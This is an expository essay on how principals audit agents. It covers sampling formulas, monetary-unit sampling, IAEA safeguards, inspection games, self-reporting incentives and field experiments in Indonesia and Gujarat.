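Suppose the depot's ledger lists 300 deliveries, and the manager invented 10 of them. Head office picks n deliveries at random and asks the supplier about each. The first invented delivery goes unchecked with probability (300 − n)/300. If it does, the second goes unchecked with probability (299 − n)/299, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance that head office misses all ten invented deliveries.

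The fractions are nearly equal, so for N items of which D are false, the product is close to (1 − n/N)^D. If β is the highest chance of missing all the false items that the principal will accept, the necessary sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Head office wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invented delivery, so β is 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, which gives 300 × 0.259, or 78 after rounding up. The exact fractions give 77. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022) gives this formula for planning nuclear inspections. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact answer was the same or at most 3 items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards.

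Head office doesn't know how many deliveries the manager invented, but it can choose D, the number to plan for, by deciding how large a fraud it wants to catch. The IAEA does this for nuclear material by dividing the amount that would matter by the average amount in each item. If each delivery is 20 sacks and head office wants to catch a loss of 200 sacks, D is 10. If it wants to catch a loss of 40, D is 2 and the sample rises to 233 deliveries.

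If the share of false entries stays the same, the length of the ledger has little effect on how many entries head office needs to check. With 3,000 deliveries, 100 of them invented, it needs to check 89. With 30,000 deliveries, 1,000 of them invented, it needs to check 90. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British audit regulator's edition of the standard on sampling, likewise states that the size of a large population has little effect on sample size. A rule such as "check 10 percent of everything" therefore requires too many checks for a long ledger and too few for a short one. For the 300 deliveries, it would mean checking 30, with only a 65 percent chance of finding an invented one.

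A clean sample doesn't prove that the ledger is honest. The plant-protection organisation NAPPO makes the same point about pest inspections, where sampling can only show, with a stated confidence, that infestation is below some level. Inspectors commonly use 99 percent confidence for plants intended for planting, but 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. This makes sense because a pest on a living plant has more chance to spread.

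The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every false item she checks. If she recognises only 70 percent of them, a sample of 78 has an 87 percent chance of exposing the manager, and she needs to check 111 items to get back to 95 percent.

Head office should draw the sample only after the manager has handed over the ledger, so that he cannot alter the chosen entries. It also needs a rule for missing paperwork. The FRC's standard requires an auditor who cannot test a selected item in any suitable way to treat it as a misstatement. Without such a rule, the manager could claim to have lost the file for each delivery he invented and let the auditor pick another entry.

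### One large error or ten small ones

A fraud spread over ten invented deliveries is fairly easy to detect because head office has to check only one of them. If the manager puts the whole fraud into a single delivery, and head office checks n of the 300 deliveries at random, the chance of finding it is only n/300.

| Chance of detection wanted | Sample if 10 of 300 are false | Sample if 1 of 300 is false |
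|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7 | 60 |
| 50 percent | 21 | 150 |
| 90 percent | 62 | 270 |
| 95 percent | 78 | 285 |

Auditors avoid this problem by sampling money instead of invoices. Suppose the 300 invoices add up to £300,000, of which £10,000 is false. The auditor picks pounds at random from the total and examines the invoice each pound belongs to, so a £10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be picked as a £1,000 one. One pound in 30 is false whether the manager invented ten small invoices or one large one, so 89 random pounds give her a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false pound.

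In practice she may pick pounds at regular intervals. With 89 picks the interval is about £3,370, so any invoice larger than that contains at least one picked pound, and she is certain to examine the £10,000 invoice.

According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Academies, the method apparently began with Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it in 1963. Audit samples often contain no errors. The usual formulas estimate uncertainty from how much the errors vary, so for these samples they put it at zero. Stringer wanted a method that still gave a sensible upper limit.

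Sampling money also makes it easy to project the errors. If a selected £1,000 invoice should have been £600, 40 percent of it is false. The auditor then assumes that 40 percent of the £3,370 it represents, about £1,350, is also false, and adds up the results for all the picks.

The method's weakness is that it rarely picks items with small recorded values. If the manager enters a £10,000 debt as £100, the auditor will probably never see it, and she has no chance of picking one that he enters as zero. The method is therefore better at catching overstated assets than understated debts. In the accounts covered by the National Academies report, errors in what customers owed were mostly overstatements, but stock was overstated and understated about equally often.

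An auditor doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes a way to recalculate limits on the total misstatement after each transaction she checks. Some of these limits follow from arithmetic. If she has checked £100,000 of a £300,000 total and found £6,000 to be false, at least 2 percent of the total is false and at most 69 percent is, since the unchecked £200,000 could all be false. The method combines these limits with statistical ones that remain valid however often she looks, so she can stop as soon as the limits are narrow enough. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will sometimes stop when it looks good only by chance.

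### From ledger to shed and from shed to ledger

All these samples come from the manager's own list, so they test whether the recorded deliveries happened (occurrence) but not whether any deliveries are missing from the list (completeness). Weighting the samples by money doesn't change this, because an unrecorded delivery has no recorded value.

Auditors deal with this in stock counts by tracing items both from the count records to the stock and from the stock to the records, as FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence* describes. Accountants often call these book-to-floor and floor-to-book tests.

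Suppose the ledger puts 40 sacks in bay 12, which is empty, and has no entry for bay 31, which holds 40. Perhaps the manager sold 40 of the company's sacks and is storing 40 for a friend. An auditor who counted the whole shed and compared totals would find nothing wrong. She would discover the missing sacks if she picked the ledger's line for bay 12 and checked the bay, and the unrecorded sacks if she picked bay 31 and checked the ledger.

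A floor-to-book test also needs a list of places to choose from. If the manager shows the auditor round, she may never see the locked room at the back. It is better for her to number the bays and rooms on a building plan drawn by someone other than the manager, and choose from those.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA uses these ideas to check that countries are not secretly taking nuclear material to make weapons. A state declares its material, and the agency divides its plants into accounting areas. For each area, the plant's operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

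MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 300 kg and then measures 1,095 kg, its MUF is 5 kg. MUF should be zero when the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies. In a plant that processes powders or liquids, it almost never is, because scales and chemical analyses are imperfect. The IAEA gives a typical uncertainty of 1 percent for plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. For a plant handling 1,000 kg, that is 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg of plutonium the agency treats as enough for a bomb. A thief could take that much, leave the loss visible in the records, and hope that it is attributed to measurement error.

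He could instead take the plutonium and keep it listed in the books as present. MUF then stays near zero, and only an outside measurement can reveal the theft. Inspectors sort similar items into groups and measure a random sample from each. They compare each result with the operator's figure, then project the differences onto the whole group. The total is the D statistic. They can also recalculate MUF from their own measurements, which helps expose a thief who has used both methods.

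How precisely the inspectors need to measure depends on how the thief spreads the loss. If he emptied a few drums, they need to check many drums, but a quick test of each is enough. If he took a little from every drum, they can check just a few, but they need to measure those precisely. Say every drum is 1 percent short and each measurement has a random error of about 1 percent. No single drum looks suspicious, but the average of 25 drums has a random error of only 0.2 percent, so the shortage stands out. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines adding such a group test to the IAEA's usual drum-by-drum tests for this reason. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every measurement in the same way, such as a scale that always reads 1 percent high.

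The IAEA's sample-size formula treats all items in a group as equally full. In reality they differ, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers a thief who empties as few items as possible. If he can get enough from the 8 fullest of 300 drums instead of 10 average ones, the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft rises from 78 drums to 94.

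### What Iraq left off its list

Iraq showed in 1991 that a state could pass these checks while running a large secret programme. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) is an account by one of the inspectors. The declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre were two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected these facilities twice a year. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on routine visits could enter only agreed points. The IAEA could seek a special inspection elsewhere, but had to consult the state first.

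After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons and authorised the IAEA to inspect any site it suspected. Iraq's first declaration left out its enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The first inspection team, in May 1991, quickly located most of the material the IAEA already knew about, and Iraqi staff helped measure it. Someone judging Iraq by that material alone would have had little reason to worry.

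One of the inspectors' first clues was that Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, had a far larger electricity supply than that work needed. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. None of this was on the list from which inspectors drew their samples, so even perfect measurements of every declared item would not have revealed it.

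In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states provide more information and wider access, according to the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which may reveal work the operator never recorded. The protocol also allows sampling of air, water and soil over a wide area, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the method.

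The IAEA distinguishes between what it knows about declared and undeclared material. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports the agency's 2020 conclusions for the 131 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. For 72, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 59, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether those states had any undeclared material. A state that wants to hide material can also refuse to join.

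### Random plots in Bengal

A principal can sample crops across a whole territory from a map. Farmers and officials can't leave a field off the map, although they can misreport what grows there. In Bengal, official figures for the jute crop depended heavily on local officers' impressions. From the late 1930s, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis replaced these estimates with random sampling. His staff chose random places on maps, went there, and recorded what was growing.

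Mahalanobis also had to decide how large each sampled patch should be. Neighbouring fields often grow the same crop, so staff usually learn more about a district from a hundred scattered acres than from a single hundred-acre block, but they spend more time walking.

His 1941–42 survey covered about 60,000 square miles with a margin of error of around 2 percent. It cost a fifteenth as much as the complete census that an official agency carried out the same year. In another comparison, the sample survey employed 600 people and cost 800,000 rupees, while a plot-by-plot count employed 33,000 and cost 8.2 million rupees. The count's production figure was 16.6 percent too low. The sample's estimate was about 20 percent higher than the count's, which puts it within 1 percent of the correct figure.

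A complete count has no sampling error, so the shortfall must have had another cause, most likely poor fieldwork. Training and supervising 33,000 people is much harder than training 600. A principal who has to choose between measuring everything badly and measuring a sample well should often choose the sample.

Mahalanobis also needed to know whether his own staff were doing their work. He used what he called interpenetrating samples. He drew two or more separate random samples across a whole district and gave each to a different team, instead of giving each team its own part of the district. Since the teams were measuring the same thing, their results should have differed only by chance.

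Suppose each team visits 400 random plots, and one reports jute on 30 percent of its plots while the other reports it on 42 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points, so at least one team probably did its work badly or made up some of its results. If each team had covered its own half of the district, nobody could have told whether the gap came from the teams or from the land. The teams also cannot simply copy each other's notes, because they visit different plots.

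Using two teams costs little more than a single survey of 800 plots, apart from the extra travel. If their results differ, someone has to revisit a few plots from each to find out which team is wrong. Matching results can also be wrong, for example if the same bad training led both teams to mistake another crop for jute.

### Surprise visits

The American drugstore chain Phar-Mor hid missing stock from its auditors for several years. As Financial Accounting Blog (2004) recounts, the auditors attended stock counts at only 4 of the chain's 300 stores, and told the company months ahead which four. Managers made sure those stores were fully stocked. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Inventory Manipulation*, the chain overstated its stock by more than $50 million, and many stores had stock on their books that didn't exist.

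The advance notice weakened the audit more than the small number of stores did. If half the stores had phantom stock, unannounced visits to four random stores would have had about a 94 percent chance of catching at least one that did. If only a tenth had it, the chance would have been about a third. With months of notice, Phar-Mor could have filled the shelves at forty audited stores, as long as it had enough goods to move around.

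How much a surprise visit can reveal depends on how long the evidence lasts. Suppose the manager sells company cement at the start of each month and replaces it three days later. A visit on a random day has a 10 percent chance of finding the shed short. Twelve such visits in a year have a 72 percent chance between them, but twelve visits on the last day of the month would find nothing. A surprise visit also shows only what is there at the time, so it can miss cement that passed through the depot last week without a record. (The prospect of surprise visits may deter some managers too.)

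The inspector also needs to get in quickly. In Iraq, inspectors asked to enter a military camp that they knew held enrichment equipment. Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. They traced it to another camp and arrived without notice. Guards there also refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

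The IAEA has since found a way to make surprise visits more useful at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator sends in its operating data in near real time, through what the agency calls mailbox declarations. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare what they find with the figures the operator has already committed to.

### Planted test items

A principal can also create an item whose true value it knows and see what the agent reports. Head office might ask a supplier to load 38 sacks onto a lorry whose paperwork says 40. If the manager records 40, he didn't count them.

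That tests the manager's care more than his honesty, because he gains nothing by hiding the shortage. To test his honesty, head office could send 42 sacks with paperwork for 40 and see whether he reports the extra two. But a manager who reports two extra sacks might still sell 50 when he has a buyer he trusts.

Planted items are especially useful for testing checkers because they show how often a checker recognises a false item. Suppose head office slips 20 false invoices into a pile, and the checker finds 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If she catches three quarters of all errors, the pile originally had about 40 real ones, and about 10 are still there. But with only 20 planted invoices, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent, which would mean the pile had between 33 and 59 real errors. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as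 planted ones. It will be too low if a fraudster disguised the real errors more carefully than head office disguised the planted ones. The same problem arises when researchers plant defects to test AI agents.

Planting items with nothing wrong with them is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the checker raises false alarms. Before IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, they can take a sample from their own hands and clothes. If uranium turns up there, they may have brought it in themselves. They also measure reference materials of known composition, which can reveal that an instrument always reads too high.

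Planted items stop working once people learn to recognise them. If every test lorry comes from the same supplier on a Monday, the manager will count carefully on Mondays. Head office should also keep its own list of planted items where the manager and the checker can't see it, and take those items out of the accounts afterwards so that they don't leave false entries in the records.

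## How often to audit and what to penalise

Head office can use the size of its sample to calculate the detection probability, which is the chance that an audit will find a false report. But a manager also considers the audit probability, which is the chance that anyone will check his report at all. If he expects no audit, the detection probability won't worry him.

### The inspection game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The inspector mainly wants to deter violations, but if one occurs, wants to detect it soon and with the highest possible probability. Researchers first built such models in the 1960s to study arms control, and later applied them to auditing, insurance and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

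Suppose a depot manager gains 10 (in thousands of pounds) from a false report that nobody detects. If an audit detects it, he loses the 10 and pays a fine of 40. With an audit probability a and a detection probability d, head office catches him with probability ad, so a false report brings him on average

10(1 − ad) − 40ad = 10 − 50ad

Lying stops being worthwhile once ad reaches 0.2. Head office must therefore audit at least 20 percent of reports if audits detect every falsehood, and at least 40 percent if they detect half. If audits detect fewer than 20 percent of falsehoods, lying remains worthwhile even when head office audits every report, so head office needs to improve its audits before adding more.

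To deter a lie, the chance of being caught must be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine. If the fine stayed at 40, deterring a manager who could gain 30 would require a 43 percent chance of being caught. Head office can either audit more often where more money is at stake or make the fine proportional to the gain. With a fine of four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a lie of any size.

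The calculation assumes that managers care only about their average takings. Many would be ashamed to lie, or would fear a large fine more than its average cost suggests, so a 20 percent audit rate is probably higher than it needs to be to keep a typical manager honest. But it would be too low to deter a manager who thinks head office audits less often than it does.

### Why audit if nobody lies?

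Now suppose that an audit costs head office 2 and always detects a lie, and that head office recovers 50 (the gain and the fine) for each lie it detects. If auditing 20 percent of reports keeps every manager honest, the audits recover nothing. Head office would save money by stopping them, and once the managers realised this, they would start lying again.

In the only equilibrium, head office audits 20 percent of reports, which leaves managers indifferent between lying and honesty. Head office is indifferent about auditing a report when the average recovery equals the cost. An audit costs 2 and recovers 50 if the report is false, so if a share q of reports is false, 50q = 2 and q is 4 percent. Out of 1,000 reports, 40 are false, and the 200 audits find about 8 of them. If an audit caught a lie only half the time, 8 percent of reports would be false.

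A higher fine may not reduce lying, because each side's behaviour depends on what the other stands to gain. If the fine goes to the Treasury, head office gets back only the 10 that the manager took, so it has no reason to audit until 20 percent of reports are false. Raising the fine from 40 to 90 would halve the audit rate to 10 percent, but 20 percent of reports would still be false.

If a head office could commit itself to auditing slightly more than 20 percent of reports, its managers would report honestly. In the first example, this would not save it any money if each lie costs it the 10 that the manager gains, because the 40 lies cost it 400 and it recovers 400 from the 8 managers it catches. But many false reports do harm that no fine can repair, for example when a manager passes off spoiled cement as sound and someone builds with it.

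*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) discusses ways to make a commitment to inspect believable. One body can plan the inspections and another carry them out, so that the people who would save money by skipping an inspection don't decide whether it happens. Publishing the inspection records lets outsiders check that the inspections took place.

### Auditing only the bad news

In the inspection game, head office treats all reports alike, but it can also make an audit depend on a report's contents. Townsend (1979) studied this possibility in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In costly state verification, one side knows the outcome and the other can learn it only by paying for an audit.

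Suppose the depot is a franchise whose owner pays head office part of his profit and would like to pay less in a bad year. If head office accepted 60 from owners who reported a good year and 40 from those who reported a mediocre one, without checking either, every owner would report a mediocre year. All owners who are not audited must therefore pay the same amount, say 60. An owner who wants to pay less has to submit to an audit, and he will do so only if his reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than 60.

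Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when the owner's profit is below a cut-off. Ordinary loans work similarly. A borrower owes a fixed sum however well the business does, and the lender examines the books only if the borrower defaults. Insurance policies with a deductible are also similar, because the insurer doesn't have to verify losses below the deductible.

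However, Townsend also found that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. Someone who falsely reports a terrible year may lose so much if caught that a fairly high chance of an audit deters him as well as a guaranteed audit would. Auditing such reports slightly less often then saves money without tempting anyone to lie.

### Random audits that depend on the report

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) work out how the probability of an audit should vary with the agent's report. Their examples include tax collectors, managers with several divisions, and brigands who demand tribute from a village, an example borrowed from the film director Akira Kurosawa.

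Suppose each franchise owner makes a profit of 100, 200 or 300, and head office wants 30 percent of it. If it catches an owner lying, it takes his whole profit. An owner who made 300 and admits it keeps 210. If he reports 100 instead, he keeps 270 unless head office audits him, in which case he keeps nothing. To deter him, head office must audit reports of 100 with a probability p such that 270(1 − p) ≤ 210, so p must be at least 22.2 percent. The same calculation for a false report of 200 gives 12.5 percent. Head office never needs to audit a report of 300, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the highest profit.

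Head office can audit even less often if it rewards honest owners. It asks for a little more in advance and refunds the whole payment when an audit confirms the report. An honest owner pays the same on average as before, but a liar pays the higher amount whenever he isn't audited and never gets a refund.

| Reported profit | Payment, no refunds | Audit rate, no refunds | Payment, with refunds | Audit rate, with refunds |
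|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 22.2% | 37.5 | 20% |
| 200 | 60 | 12.5% | 66.7 | 10% |
| 300 | 90 | 0% | 90 | 0% |

Border and Sobel proved that in efficient schemes, generally, the audit probability falls as the reported profit rises, the highest report is never audited, and an audit never leaves an honest agent worse off. Low reports get more audits here because owners gain by understating their profits. If a depot manager gains by overstating his stock, his high figures need more audits.

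The refunds create another commitment problem. Once head office has paid for an audit and found the owner honest, it would rather keep his money. Villagers might not believe brigands who promised to search a house and take nothing. Border and Sobel suggest, not altogether seriously, that the brigands could swear by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy whose staff have no reason to break the promise. If an agent expects to lose everything in any audit, honest or not, random audits are no better for the principal than always auditing some reports and never auditing others.

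This model also assumes that agents are risk-neutral. Mookherjee and Png studied agents who dislike risk. Their 1989 paper extended Townsend's analysis to random audits and gave conditions under which random audits are best, according to Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*. Border and Sobel found that the case for refunds still holds when agents dislike risk, but they could not establish that audits should still become steadily less frequent as income rises.

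### When the agent cannot pay a large fine

If fines had no limit, head office would hardly need to audit at all. In the inspection game, a fine of 9,990 would deter a manager who gains 10 even if head office audited only one report in a thousand. Townsend noticed the same thing in his model, where the audit probability can come close to zero if the principal can punish as severely as it likes.

Real managers don't have £10 million, and Border and Sobel assume that nobody can pay more than he owns, a restriction economists call limited liability. If the manager can pay a fine of only 10, head office has to audit 50 percent of reports, even if its audits are perfect. If audits detect only half the lies in the reports they check, it has to audit every report. If they detect fewer, fines can't deter him, and head office has to reduce what he gains by lying, for instance by making less of his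 pay depend on the figure he reports.

A principal also can't avoid the problem by offering a tiny chance of an enormous reward for honesty. This works in theory, but agents will stop believing in the reward once it exceeds what the principal could pay.

### Discounts for admitting faults

Some faults occur even when people are careful, and a principal may want to hear about them quickly. Wagner and Knoepfle credit Kaplow and Shavell (1994) with adding self-reporting to the economic theory of law enforcement and observing that it reduces the cost of monitoring.

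Suppose damp ruins part of a depot's stock. If the manager hides this, he has a 20 percent chance of an audit that costs him 50, or 10 on average. Head office can offer to charge him only 9 if he admits it. He is then better off confessing, but still has almost as much reason to keep the roof in good repair. If 100 out of 1,000 managers admit a fault, head office needs to audit only 20 percent of the other 900, which saves 20 audits. It can also start repairing the damage at once.

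Head office should not reduce the charge to nothing, because managers would then have less reason to prevent damp. It must also keep auditing managers who report no faults, because the risk of an audit makes the discount attractive. Real schemes combine audits with discounts. According to Wagner and Knoepfle, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early and suspends inspections until they comply again. Wang and colleagues report that the clothing company Levi's ends its contract with a supplier that conceals a failure, but works with one that admits it.

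Wagner and Knoepfle also examine how such a discount should change over time. In their model, a depot can fall below a standard at any moment, and the manager's effort affects how often this happens and how soon the depot recovers. Only he can see its condition, unless head office pays for an inspection. The best arrangement for head office has two phases:

- While the manager reports that the depot meets the standard, he pays nothing, and head office inspects at regular intervals. If an inspection finds a fault he has not disclosed, he pays the maximum penalty.
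- When he reports a fault, he pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until he reports that the depot has recovered. Head office does not inspect during this time.

The steady fine is needed because a manager who could avoid both inspections and effort by admitting a fault would have little reason to fix it quickly. The lump sum starts low after each inspection and rises as the next one approaches. Head office has to offer the largest discount for admitting a fault just after an inspection, when the manager has the best chance of quietly recovering before the next one.

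### When the agent can pay to hide the truth

A higher penalty can also lead an agent to spend more on concealment. Wang and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which developed software to evade emissions tests instead of fitting its cars with more expensive equipment. In their model, a problem arises at a random time, and only the agent knows about it. He can disclose it and pay part of the cost of fixing it, fix it himself secretly, or pay to hide it from auditors.

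Suppose hiding a problem costs the agent 80 and works perfectly, while the maximum penalty is 100. If head office charges more than 80 for disclosure, the agent will hide the problem. Wang and colleagues found that head office should begin with a period without audits, during which the charge for disclosure gradually rises to 80. After that, it should audit at random, with the same probability each day, and restart the cycle after a clean audit.

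The necessary audit rate depends on what the agent gains by waiting. If he values money a year from now at about 10 percent less than money today, putting off a charge of 80 for a year is worth about 8 to him. If an audit catches him before he has hidden the problem, he pays 100 instead of 80, which is 20 more. A rate of 0.4 audits a year removes his reason to wait, since 0.4 × 20 = 8. At that rate, the first audit after the quiet period comes two and a half years later on average.

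An audit on a date known in advance would be wasteful here. The evening before, an agent with an undisclosed problem would pay almost 100 to avoid a certain penalty of 100. But head office cannot charge him more than 80 for confessing, because he could hide the problem for 80 instead. The threat is therefore stronger than necessary, and a random audit would cost less while still giving him enough reason to confess.

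In numerical examples, Wang and colleagues found that the best audit frequency first rose and then fell as concealment became less effective. When audits start to work despite concealment, head office can rely more on audits and less on discounts. As audits improve further, it needs fewer of them.

### When to use a fixed schedule

Random audits are usually cheaper, but only if the agent believes they will happen. A manager who has not seen an inspector for a year can't tell whether he was lucky or head office has stopped inspecting. If head office promises to come every March, he will notice when it doesn't. Head office therefore keeps each appointment, because managers would stop believing it was watching if it missed one. Wagner and Knoepfle show that a predictable schedule is at least as good as a random one when the principal cannot commit itself in advance.

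Their result holds only if faults last. A roof that the manager neglected in April will probably still leak in June, so one visit in June reveals something about the whole spring. Missing stock is different, because a manager who knows the date of a visit can fill the shelves for that day, as Phar-Mor's managers did.

In 2020 the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, announced that it would choose more of the audits it inspects at random. Wagner and Knoepfle warn that this could weaken its oversight in the long run, particularly as it was also relaxing reporting standards. Their proposal to make inspection records public seems a reasonable answer to the worry about random selection, since anyone could then count the board's inspections.

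In Wang and colleagues' model, the principal can commit to an audit policy in advance, and a fixed schedule is best only if two conditions hold. Fixing the problem must cost at least as much as the largest penalty the agent can bear, so that the agent isn't tempted to fix it secretly. Concealment must also be imperfect and expensive enough that the principal can ignore it. If neither condition holds, but the principal can prove that its random draws are honest, it should audit at random.

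### An experiment on Indonesian roads

These models assume that agents respond to the risk of an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work. Villagers elected a team to buy materials, hire workers and report how it spent the money. The government's development audit agency normally audited about 4 percent of projects.

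After the villages had received their budgets but before they started building, Olken arranged for 283 of them to learn that the agency would certainly audit their project. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. He randomised by subdistrict, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other and might have expected an audit too.

To estimate what each road had cost, Olken sent engineers to dig ten 40-centimetre-square holes in it and measure the layers. His surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some sand always blows off the lorry, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears when nobody steals any. He then compared his estimate with the village's own report.

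In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected one. From his various estimates, Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. One estimate for the road itself was only 4.8 points, which could have been chance, but the estimates that included culverts and retaining walls were consistently around 9 points. The percentages for each group are less certain than the difference between them, because they depend on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

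The teams had overstated quantities rather than prices, probably because anyone can check the price of gravel but few people will dig up a road to measure how much is in it. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough by itself. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than villages audited only after Olken's engineers had finished.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when every village expected an audit. Even a guaranteed audit deters theft only if the auditors can prove the theft and someone then punishes the thief. The auditors reported faults in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or oral tenders, which would not support a prosecution. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell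 to about 6 percent.

Some officials may have found another way to profit, by giving relatives paid work on the road. In audited villages, close and distant relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get this work, and relatives of village government officials were 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 percent. The auditors examined receipts and the road, but not who had been hired. Relatives may have been more reliable workers, and Olken regards the evidence of nepotism as suggestive.

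He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages his staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the team accounted for its spending, and in others they attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither method reduced overall missing spending by more than about 3 percentage points, and the effect could have been zero.

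The invitations did reduce missing wages, by between 14 and 22 percentage points. Workers have good reason to complain about stolen pay, but a villager who objects to thin gravel does all the work and shares the benefit with everyone else. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads did so, they seem to have favoured people who would praise the project. A principal who relies on the public for information should therefore ask people about their own wages or deliveries, and not let the agent choose whom to ask.

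Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimates a net gain of about $245 per village after including the longer life of the roads and other costs and benefits. He suspects that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have given better value, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits while much of the deterrence may come from the first few. He did not test an intermediate rate, and the experiment covered only one round of building, so villages had little time to learn how to bribe the auditors.

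## Choosing who checks and limiting self-certification

An audit won't worry a manager who can bribe the auditor or pick a lenient one. In most industries he can pick the auditor, because the company under audit hires and pays its own. An auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason not to find anything wrong.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and negotiated the fees, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

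Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, four things changed:

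- A lottery gave each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

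Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for particles in chimney gas fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. The auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring, which hid the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

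Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the back-checks. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

The regulator got this result without having to find more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied.

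About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, gives the reduction as 28 percent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where a plant exceeded it by less than half, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished even if its auditor reported honestly. The size of the average reduction is somewhat uncertain because it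 depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves it.

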